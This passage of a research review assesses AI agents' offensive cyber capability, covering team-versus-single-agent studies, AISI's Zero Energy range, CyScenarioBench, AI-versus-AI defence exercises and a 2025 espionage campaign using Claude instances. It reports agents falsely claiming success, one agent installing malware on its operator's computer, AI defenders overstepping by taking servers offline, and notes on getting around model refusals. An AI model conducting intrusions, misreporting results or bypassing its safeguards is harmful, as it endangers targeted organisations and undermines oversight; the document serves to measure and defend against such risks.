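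Some of the help that older models needed is already becoming less important. Anthropic compared two of its models on a simulated network without the Incalmo toolkit from Singer and colleagues' research. Claude Sonnet 3.5 misdiagnosed the situation and gave up, while Sonnet 4.5 progressed from reconnaissance to copying data out. Security Boulevard's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Sonnet 4.5 can succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit, so the toolkit was still useful for most of them. Because it consisted largely of ordinary programs, the result is better evidence about the value of tools than about the value of teams.

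Specialised roles may not require separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills can perform nearly as well as a team, with far fewer tokens and less delay. However, the agent gets worse at choosing among skills when there are too many, especially if they are similar.

*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, reports that adding agents never produced a reliable gain for small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models did gain on some tasks, but on reasoning tasks their accuracy fell sharply once the team grew past its best size. Together with Kim and colleagues' results, this suggests that teams help most when a model can use other agents' work but can't do the whole task alone. The pattern is tentative because the two studies used different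 models and tasks.

If it holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for today's tasks but useful for harder ones. A network that one agent can now take over can no longer show whether a team helps, but a larger or better-defended network might. None of the comparisons above tested a current model both as a single agent and as a team, with the same large token budget, on a network hard enough to reveal a difference.

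### The model or the whole system

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that "the real unit of cyber risk is increasingly the full AI system", meaning the model together with its tools, its freedom to act and the software that connects them. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it sells cyber services and the report urges the United States to speed up its use of AI agents in both attack and defence.

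The report introduces the Cyber Weapon Index, which averages a model's score for finding flaws in software and its score for how far it gets through an intrusion, with and without login details supplied in advance. Booz Allen judged progress from the test network's own records, a good precaution because agents often report false successes. In the original test of 18 models, Claude Mythos came top with 74 for finding flaws and 86 for intrusion, an index of 80. Seventeen of the models got into the network, but only Mythos completed every stage. Booz Allen later tested newer models and revised the ranking.

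To measure how much the system around a model matters, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the system, which a ranking of models doesn't do. Singer, Lin and Peng did this with their colleagues, and their results support Booz Allen's broader point. Peng and colleagues' 13 specialised systems scored from 18 to 88 with the same DeepSeek model. The 2026 survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* likewise says that memory, tools and the way agents work together can affect results as much as the model does.

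But other parts of a system often affect its performance more than the number of agents does. In Lin and colleagues' test, the two single agents that used GPT-5 were 19.2 points apart, while the team beat the better of them by 14.6. Changing the models had a larger effect than either. The team scored 53.2 with GPT-5 and 95.2 with a mixture of other models.

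## Cyber-range tests without a defending team

The comparisons between teams and single agents mostly used older models on fairly short tasks. The best evidence about current models working for hours comes from cyber ranges, and in most of these nobody responds to the intruder. These tests mainly measure whether AI agents can complete a whole intrusion unopposed. In April 2026, the best model could sometimes do so on a weakly protected network. By December, two models had done so in every completed run on a much better protected network, although a mistake in the set-up gave them a head start.

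### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, represents about 20 hours of human work. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps, more than halfway through the range. An intruder that stalls at step 18 hasn't taken over the network, but responders still have to find out which machines it reached and clean them.

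AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these success rates precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. For 6 of 10, the range is about 26% to 88%, so the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck.

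Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, also suggest that the newer version was better. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the range as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so AISI drew no conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment.

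The number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. If every step were equally hard and the model got one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 98.4% per step to finish The Last Ones 6 times in 10, but only about 84% to finish Cooling Tower 3 times in 10. The steps in Cooling Tower are evidently bigger or harder, and the testers decide where one step ends and the next begins.

### Zero Energy

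Both ranges were small and poorly protected, and the attacker started with network access. AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. On 1 December 2026 it published results for the hardest so far, Zero Energy.

The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). It has separate corporate, management and research parts. AISI built it with the US security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The work took five months.

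The designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a route for the attacker, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy. If every model had failed, the reason might have been that no route existed, but a success is harder to discount. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details for the company's main systems. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, and the testers gave no further guidance.

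Zorz and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are much firmer evidence of reliability than 6 out of 10, because they would be very unlikely if its true success rate were below about 74%.

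The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run by the same model took nearly three times as long. A 15-hour intrusion spans almost two eight-hour shifts, which gives people time to stop it. Even at the centre Khalili and colleagues studied, where alerts waited two hours on average, an analyst would have opened an early alert with most of the intrusion still to come. But nobody was watching Zero Energy, so the results don't show whether an analyst would have recognised any of the activity as an attack.

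The low cost of a run may matter more than its speed. At the median cost, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs, and someone with enough computing power could launch them all at once. Hiring that many skilled human intruders would cost far more. This estimate assumes access to a model without its safeguards, which AISI had but ordinary customers don't.

The models also formed hypotheses about the systems they encountered, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. This behavior makes it less likely that they were just repeating procedures from their training data. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

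### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real company

The most awkward limitation is a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal services from their starting computer without first taking over any of the company's outward-facing machines. The results therefore provide little evidence about the models' ability to break in from outside, although the models still had to go from this internal access to controlling the research systems.

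The range's computers ran automated security software, but the range had no security operations centre, and no person or AI system responded to the intruder. AISI also switched off one group of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. The software updates dated from before September 2026, so the models may have been able to use flaws that a company with up-to-date systems would have fixed.

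The models were also tested with their safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public versions. Testing without safeguards is the right way to judge what the technology can do, but the results are a poor guide to what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do.

Other differences from the range could make real networks harder or easier to attack. Zero Energy is small, and all its systems are on its own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. Most organisations rely on cloud services, which the range lacked. But real networks also have forgotten old systems and employees whom an attacker can deceive, and Zero Energy had neither. An average company might well be easier to break into, at least until somebody noticed the attack. AISI adds that better supporting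 software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results. In response to the results, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI tracks how fast models are improving with a measure called the cyber time horizon. Results from a handful of ranges can't show this, because each new range is a different test. Testers estimate how long a human expert would need for each of a set of self-contained security tasks, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of expert time, though the model itself might take more or less time.

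If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of:

2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time *d* was 8 months, which means that the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. The size of this revision after only three months is a reason not to rely heavily on either estimate.

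The human times are one source of error. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If every time were twice the true value, each model's horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that affect only the long tasks are worse because they distort the trend. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

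The trend also rests on a small number of models, but leaving out any one of them still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, has published results that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. These results support the trend because software engineering and hacking require similar skills, although the two groups' methods may share some weaknesses.

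AISI also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget in its range tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. The low cap keeps results comparable over time, but it understates every model's ability. It may also understate the rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

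Two models then exceeded the trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 did the same for five of them, and for the sixth once AISI removed the cap. At one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon of 16 minutes would take about 23 months to reach eight hours, but Mythos Preview came out only about six months after Sonnet 4.5. This comparison is rough, since Sonnet 4.5 may already have been below the trend line and six tasks are too few to measure a horizon precisely. Still, luck on a few tasks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

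AISI can't tell whether the two models' results are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The longest task in its collection takes an expert 12 hours, so it has almost no tasks hard enough to measure a stronger model. The measure also covers only self-contained tasks, not whole intrusions.

### Scenarios built from real incidents

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a different kind of test, with ten long scenarios. Its designers study real incidents, work out which decisions and constraints the attackers faced, and build new environments that pose similar problems. They keep the scenarios private so that models can't have memorised the answers. Some scenarios include simulated employees with varying levels of caution, and monitoring tools that react to the attacker. The scenarios are therefore less passive than The Last Ones, though no human security team is on duty.

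The latest scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Earlier scores come from *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI collected them from AI developers' reports and checked with Irregular that the scores from different developers were comparable.

| Model | Average success rate on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
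| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of Irregular's ten scenarios but failed about 41% of the time overall, even though it solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, in every completed run. A perfect score on that range therefore doesn't mean that a model can complete any intrusion it attempts. The simulated staff and monitoring tools may account for some of the failures, or the scenarios may demand kinds of work that Zero Energy doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol had some success in Irregular's scenarios but none in Zero Energy.

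Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, again with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. AISI had also hardened the Zero Energy network, but the results may differ because a network combines many products and settings, any of which might give an attacker a way in, while a single well-built product may have none.

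On Irregular's short exercises in avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was better at nearly everything else. The gap between the two models on a range without defenders could therefore be much larger than the gap against an alert security team. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, which makes the unflattering results somewhat more credible.

### Eight ranges that anyone can inspect

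AISI and Irregular keep their environments private, so outsiders cannot check much of the detail. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of ranges that other researchers can run. Its tests of movement through networks use eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total. Of these, 43 are on an intended route and the other 113 are dead ends, which is closer to a real network than a range where every machine matters.

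Liu and colleagues tested six AI systems, with three attempts at each range. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, did best, completing 31.7% of the network tasks on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, completed 15.0%. The score measures how far a system got in taking over machines, not the share of ranges it took over completely. In some ranges the top systems took over nearly everything, and in others they got no further than the entry point.

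The time limit partly explains the low scores. Each attempt could run for at most two hours and take at most 500 actions, while the fastest Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra took more than five hours. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that higher limits might raise the success rates. The models tested were also older than the Astra models and still had safeguards that sometimes worked. Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 trials, which Liu and colleagues excluded from its score. A real attacker would have had to get around those refusals or switch to another model.

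Allowing three attempts at each task raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 31.7% to 43.9%. If each attempt had an independent 31.7% chance of success, the rate would have risen to about 68%. The gain was smaller because some tasks were easy for the model and it failed others every time. A coordinated team can therefore probably outperform repeated attempts with a lower success rate than the formula for independent attempts suggests.

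Many attempts failed because agents spent much of their effort on machines with no usable weakness, or didn't thoroughly search the machines they had taken over for information that would help with the next one. When Liu and colleagues told the agents about specific weaknesses in advance, the best score rose to 46.3%. The agents still failed more than half the tasks, so finding weaknesses was only part of their difficulty.

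Some of these ranges included antivirus software, decoy services or a simulated defender. The agents coped with some of the software, but they repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. A competent team reading those logs would have had plenty of evidence to investigate.

### Whether the capabilities were overhyped

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in cyber skills, but some sceptics suspected it was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe. In June 2026, before the Astra models came out, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence.

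It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI found that the two sides had partly been talking about different versions of Mythos Preview. Some tests had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected companies in April was much stronger. Several older benchmarks were also so nearly solved that they couldn't separate the two models.

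Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence about finding new flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, and reported four false positives.

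Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype, with a clear jump in exploiting flaws and a less certain one in finding them. This seems fair, but it doesn't independently confirm the range results, because the index includes both AISI's first two ranges and CyScenarioBench. The index does show the jump in a wide variety of other tests as well. By December, the Zero Energy results had made the sceptics' position much harder to defend.

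### One agent or several

None of these tests compared a team of agents with a lone agent. AISI, as quoted by Epoch AI, describes The Last Ones and Cooling Tower as tests in which an "AI agent" has to find and carry out the whole attack by itself. Liu and colleagues ran one agent system in each trial. Irregular reports scores for individual models and says its benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several instances of a model working together. AISI's summary of Zero Energy doesn't give the number of agents per run, but Zorz mentions the possibility of a human "steering the agent", which suggests there was only one.

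These tests are therefore good evidence that a model can complete an intrusion when nobody interferes, but no evidence that coordination helps. On Zero Energy, a team of agents could hardly improve on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, though it might still cut the 15 hours. AgentCyberRange leaves far more room for improvement. Its agents lost time on dead ends, and searching many machines can be divided up, which is the kind of work teams did best in Kim and colleagues' experiments. But better organisation alone may not be enough. Liu and colleagues gave the cases that every agent had failed to a system designed for penetration testing, and it failed too.

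An agent can also benefit from another's work without any coordination. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made on the same system. Testers can prevent this by resetting the range between runs, but responders can't. If they only partly remove an intruder, the next agent may start well ahead of where the first did.

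## Cyber-range exercises with active defenders

A few exercises include active defenders. In those with the most detailed results, both sides are AI agents, so the results show how far an attack gets against resistance but not how a human team would cope. Exercises with human defenders are often larger and more realistic, but their organisers have published few measurements.

### Twenty attacks on two networks

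*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) reports 20 experiments that set AI agents configured as five known hacking groups against AI defenders. APT28, APT29 and APT44 belong to Russian intelligence agencies, APT41 is Chinese, and Lazarus is North Korean. The attackers worked as a team and always used Claude Opus 4.6. The defender used either the same model or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers.

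Each imitation group attacked two simulated networks, once against each defender. The enterprise range represented a technology company with about 20 machines. The military range had about 15, split between a healthcare provider and a government agency. Defenders had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attackers then had about five and a half hours. The table shows how many machines the attackers took over.

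| Imitated group | Enterprise range, Opus 4.6 defending | Enterprise range, alias2-mini defending | Military range, Opus 4.6 defending | Military range, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| APT29 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| APT41 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| APT44 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Lazarus | 8 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

All ten enterprise runs counted as compromises. On the military range, Balassone and colleagues recorded nine successful defences and one draw. Only two machines were lost there, both after the defender's session had ended.

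The difference between the two ranges is slightly smaller than it looks, because losing two machines counted as a compromise on the enterprise range but as a successful defence on the military one. If it counted as a defence on both, the enterprise range would have nine compromises and the military range none. If it counted as a compromise on both, the totals would be ten and one. "Compromise" also covers very different results. One attacker reached only the firewalls at the edge of the company's network, while another took over all 12 machines within its reach, including the defender's own.

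Spotting the attacker early didn't guarantee a good result. The fastest defender detected the attacker after about 8 minutes but still lost all 12 machines. In another enterprise run, the attacker took control of the company's whole account system in 84 minutes, and the defender never noticed. On the military range, one defender never noticed the attacker but lost nothing.

Some defenders also damaged their own networks. One using Opus 4.6 caused five incidents by tightening security settings too aggressively, and another using alias2-mini locked itself out of machines it was supposed to protect.

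### Whether the network or the defender decided the result

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone determined which side won. Gateways divided the military network into sections, so an attacker who reached its outer machines couldn't easily go further. The enterprise network had fewer effective barriers, and some of its systems still used default passwords.

Their experiments can't establish this, because the two ranges differed in several ways. Weak passwords may have mattered as much as the layout. Across all 20 runs, the most effective defense was replacing the default passwords on security tools, which a defender can do on any network.

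Counting only wins and losses also hides the defender's influence. On the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 lost 4.6 machines on average, while the smaller alias2-mini lost 9.8. Alias2-mini lost more against all five groups. If the two defenders were equally good, the chance of that would be only about 3%, or (½)⁵.

Every network was defended in all 20 runs, so the runs can't show how much difference having a defender made. But in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published two months earlier, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to attack the same two ranges with and without defenders.

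| Range | Defender | Length of attack | Machines taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None (better of two sessions) | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Military | None (first session) | 4 h 10 min | 3 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |

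On the enterprise range, the stronger defender apparently tripled the attacker's time and almost halved its gains, while the weaker one made little difference, but each defender was tested only once. In the other undefended session, the attacker took just 6 machines in about five hours because several workstations crashed, so a result of 6 isn't necessarily due to the defender.

On the military range, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over both organisations, even though nobody was defending them. In its first session, which lasted just over four hours, it compromised three machines. The attacker in the June experiments had five and a half hours, so it probably would not have got far even without a defender. Having a defender may have reduced the loss from about three machines to none, but the network itself seems to have limited the attacker more than the defender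 did.

It is less clear whether the military defence would have held for two days. Balassone and colleagues argue that extra time wouldn't have mattered, because the attackers had run out of options and were repeating the same scans. But the attacker that faced no defender also controlled only the firewalls at the end of its first session, and it got through in later sessions. A newer model might have found a way in sooner. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, which also has separate sections, in every run, though it had a head start and faced no defender.

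The defenders had advantages that real responders often lack. They knew an attack was coming and could prepare for it. In the earlier experiments, they also had a full description of the network and administrator passwords for every machine. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the harder case in which the intruder is already inside when the defender starts work. Several of the people behind both studies work for Alias Robotics, which makes the agents and alias2-mini, or for the company that supplied the ranges.

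The attackers in these defended runs worked as teams, but neither study tested a lone agent against the same defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose to use a team because it had done best in their undefended sessions. Those sessions were also their attempts to conquer the ranges, so they weren't a controlled comparison. The results show that a team of agents can beat an AI defender on a weakly protected network, but not that a lone agent would have failed.

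### What counts as a successful defence

A defender can always keep an intruder out by cutting everything off, but a company that did this would also halt its own business. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on a simpler network of 30 machines, an attacker facing no defender captured 20 of 30 planted markers in an hour-long session. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured none, but only because the defenders had made every server unreachable. One central defender did this for $1.31 in model fees, compared with $63 for 30 separate agents using the same model.

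Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested the assumption that AI favours attackers. They ran 23 matches between two AI teams on Hack The Box, a commercial hacking platform. Both teams received identical machines with the same weaknesses. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

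The attackers gained access in 13 of 46 attempts, or 28%. Whether the defenders did better depends on what they had to achieve.

| What counts as a successful defence | Teams that achieved it |
|---|---|
| No intruder got in | 33 of 46 (72%) |
| The team repaired at least one weakness | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| It repaired a weakness and kept its services fully available | 11 of 46 (24%) |
| It did both, and no intruder got in | 7 of 46 (15%) |

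The 72% figure follows from the number of successful attacks, and Balassone and colleagues didn't use it as a measure of defence. It would overstate the defenders' performance, since many attackers failed on their own. The 15% figure understates their performance, because a team that found nothing to repair was counted as failing even if nobody entered its machine.

Balassone and colleagues found that defenders did significantly better than attackers only when a repair counted as success regardless of whether the service kept running. Under the two stricter definitions, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers describe the two sides as close to parity. But 46 results are too few to establish parity. If a successful defence requires both repairing a weakness and keeping services running, the attackers' true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage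 points below the defenders' to 22 points above it.

The comparison is also uneven because it tightens the definition of success for defenders but not for attackers. Getting in is only the start of an attack. Six of the 46 teams (13%) went on to capture a planted marker, and only one gained full control of the opposing machine. If attackers had to gain full control and defenders had to meet the strictest definition of success, defenders would lead by 15% to 2%.

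Keeping services running decided more matches than hacking did. Twelve matches ended in draws, three went to a team that had captured a marker, and service availability decided the other eight. Some defending agents broke a service by changing settings unrelated to the weakness.

People who expect AI to favour attackers argue that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to close all of them. Attackers can also keep trying after they fail, and organisations repair weaknesses slowly because a bad repair might interrupt important services. The matches tested little of this, because each side had a single machine and the same 15 minutes, and no defender had to wait for a manager's permission. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents.

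Balassone and colleagues' result weakens the idea that language models are inherently better at attack than defence, at least for a mid-2025 model on short tasks. They don't claim that it applies to every organisation. Attackers might still have an advantage because of how organisations work, rather than what the models can do.

### AI attackers against people

The closest public case of AI agents attacking human defenders is the April 2026 final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an annual US contest. Ten teams of eight students defended networks against experienced professionals, several of whom used AI agents. Anthropic entered an eleventh team of up to 32 AI agents, which worked with little human help. According to *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, the AI team came seventh.

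The AI team beat four of the ten student teams, but the ranking partly reflects who attacked each team. The two attackers who relied most heavily on AI concentrated on the AI team, while their colleagues attacked the students. The result therefore may not mean that AI defenders are already as good as many capable beginners. Much stronger models have also come out since April.

The agents did coordinate during the attacks. While one attacker was out buying lunch, one of his agents broke into a machine and shared its findings with the others. Another attacker had his agents work across several dozen machines while he planned the next stage. But the professionals still chose the tasks and watched for mistakes, and one agent installed malicious software on its own operator's computer. This makes it hard to say how much of the pressure on the students came from the agents. The Star also gives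 no times for detection or containment, so the final scores are the only measure of how the students coped.

Standoff, an exercise run by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, is a better test of investigation. In October 2026, security teams from government, banking, retail and other sectors spent eight hours reconstructing attacks by people and AI agents. They also had to work out which attackers were human (Antipov, 2026, *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники*). The scoring reflected the likely harm to a business, giving more weight to speed when an attack disrupted equipment and to thorough evidence when it exposed personal data.

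That scoring is closer to the real priorities of incident response than a count of captured machines. However, the teams investigated the attacks and did not try to contain them as they happened, and Antipov gives no response times. Positive Technologies' automated investigation system also took part, but the company published no score to compare with the human teams' scores. The agents may not have been very demanding opponents, since only 33 of 310 agents in a related September test completed the whole training attack.

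### NATO exercises

The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Estonia runs the largest exercises. More than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations took part in Locked Shields in April 2026, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). They defended simulated national systems, including power grids and satellite controls, against live attacks. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, quotes a CCDCOE representative who called language models "a massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. This is a first-hand impression, given without supporting figures.

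Mauno Pihelgas, who took part in the final rehearsal in March, writes on the community site of the software company Dynatrace that 16 teams faced about 6,000 attacks. That is roughly 375 per team if the organisers spread them evenly. An attack in such an exercise may be anything from a defaced web page to a long intrusion, so the total is a poor measure of how many serious incidents a team can handle. It also doesn't show how many attacks involved AI.

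Pihelgas was on a research team that tested AI agents as defenders. In one experiment, several machines had the same weakness, and the agent on each machine found it independently at a slightly different time. He thinks detection would have been much faster if the agents had shared their findings. This is a plausible argument for coordination among defenders, but his team evidently didn't test it with agents that could communicate.

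CCDCOE also runs Crossed Swords, which trains people in offensive as well as defensive operations. In *Exercise Crossed Swords*, Dall and Hladky (2025) describe an experiment at the 2025 exercise that used AI models for planning but not in any intrusion. Participants wrote plans without AI and then with it, and AI gave them some results in seconds that would otherwise have taken hours.

AI had a larger role in the next exercise. *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026) reports that more than 250 people from over 40 countries took part between 2 and 6 November 2026. The organisers brought AI agents into the offensive training, according to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026). *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an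 exercise that month. These reports show that military teams are practising with AI attackers, but they don't establish how well human defenders performed against them.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes an exercise at the Pentagon in April 2026 in which 14 executives from technology companies spent half a day discussing the use of AI agents in cyber defence. A discussion like this, with no network involved, can reveal disagreements about who has authority to act, but it can't measure how fast anyone responds.

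### Measuring when a team falls behind

No publicly reported exercise appears to have set coordinated AI agents against a human response team and measured when the team fell behind. The student final had AI attackers and human defenders but no published response times. Balassone and colleagues measured detection times, but only for AI defenders.

To fill the gap, organisers would need a timeline for every intrusion. It would record when the attacker first acted, when the first alert appeared, when an analyst opened it, when defenders declared an incident, and when they contained and then removed the intruder. Organisers can take the time of the attacker's first action from their own records of the attack, so they can also count the intrusions that defenders missed or wrongly dismissed, which a real company can't do.

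Organisers couldn't judge a team's capacity from a timeline alone. They would also need to record how many people worked on each case and for how long, and how much of the delay came from waiting for approval. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a team was slow because it had too few analysts or because nobody could reach the manager.

The number of open cases over time would show whether the team was keeping up or falling further behind. But a team could clear its backlog and still suffer serious damage if some attackers reached their goals while their cases were waiting, so organisers would also have to compare the time taken to contain each attacker with the time that attacker needed to reach its goal.

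They should also count the harmless machines that defenders isolated, the hours services were down, and the intruders that came back after the team thought it had removed them. Otherwise, a team could appear to keep up by disconnecting everything, as the AI defenders did on the 30-machine network.

To find out whether coordination matters, organisers would have to subject comparable teams to the same number of intrusions by agents that have the same total token budget but can't communicate. Attacks by human professionals would be another useful comparison. Several teams would need to face each kind of attack, because a single result could reflect an unusually good or tired team.

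The setting would also have to resemble ordinary work more closely than most exercises do. Participants know that attackers are coming and have usually put their normal duties aside. Analysts in a real centre must find a few genuine intrusions among many false alarms, so an exercise without a realistic flow of harmless alerts would probably overestimate their capacity. A two-day event also can't show how overtime and postponed work affect people by the third week.

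Some of the data may already exist. Pihelgas notes that Locked Shields produces records of attackers' behaviour and defenders' decisions, which researchers can study long after the exercise ends. If those records include reliable timestamps and show which attacks used AI agents, CCDCOE could estimate part of what is missing without running a new exercise.

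## Intrusions that people carried out with AI agents

People have used AI agents to break into real organisations since at least 2025. Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from case reports by victims, governments and companies that investigate intrusions. Unlike most cyber-range tests, these attacks targeted working organisations that might notice an intruder and respond. But whoever publishes a report chooses what to disclose, and often leaves out how the attackers divided the work or how long the victims took to recover.

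The table grades each attack by whether it involved AI assistance, one agent, or several coordinating agents. The grades are based on the reporters' own descriptions, which outsiders can rarely check. People chose to carry out all of these attacks, unlike the unintended intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face.

| Attack | Grade | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Several agents | Chose targets and approved the main steps |
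| Mexican government agencies, 2025–26 | One agent | Gave frequent instructions |
| Taiwanese government agencies, July 2026 | Several agents | Also attacked by conventional means |
| Ukrainian organisations, from July 2026 | Several agents in part of the campaign | Attacked energy companies by hand |
| European Commission, October 2026 | No grade possible | Not disclosed |
| Incidents reported to the NCSC, from September 2026 | No common grade possible | Not disclosed case by case |

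### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of any of these attacks. In mid-September 2025, the company detected people using its model Claude to spy on organisations. It attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into about one target in six.

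The operators gave Claude a target. Claude then divided the attack into tasks and passed them to other instances of itself, which searched the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, moved through the network and sorted stolen data. The instances worked on several targets at once and kept a separate record for each, so an attack could resume days later without a person reconstructing what had happened.

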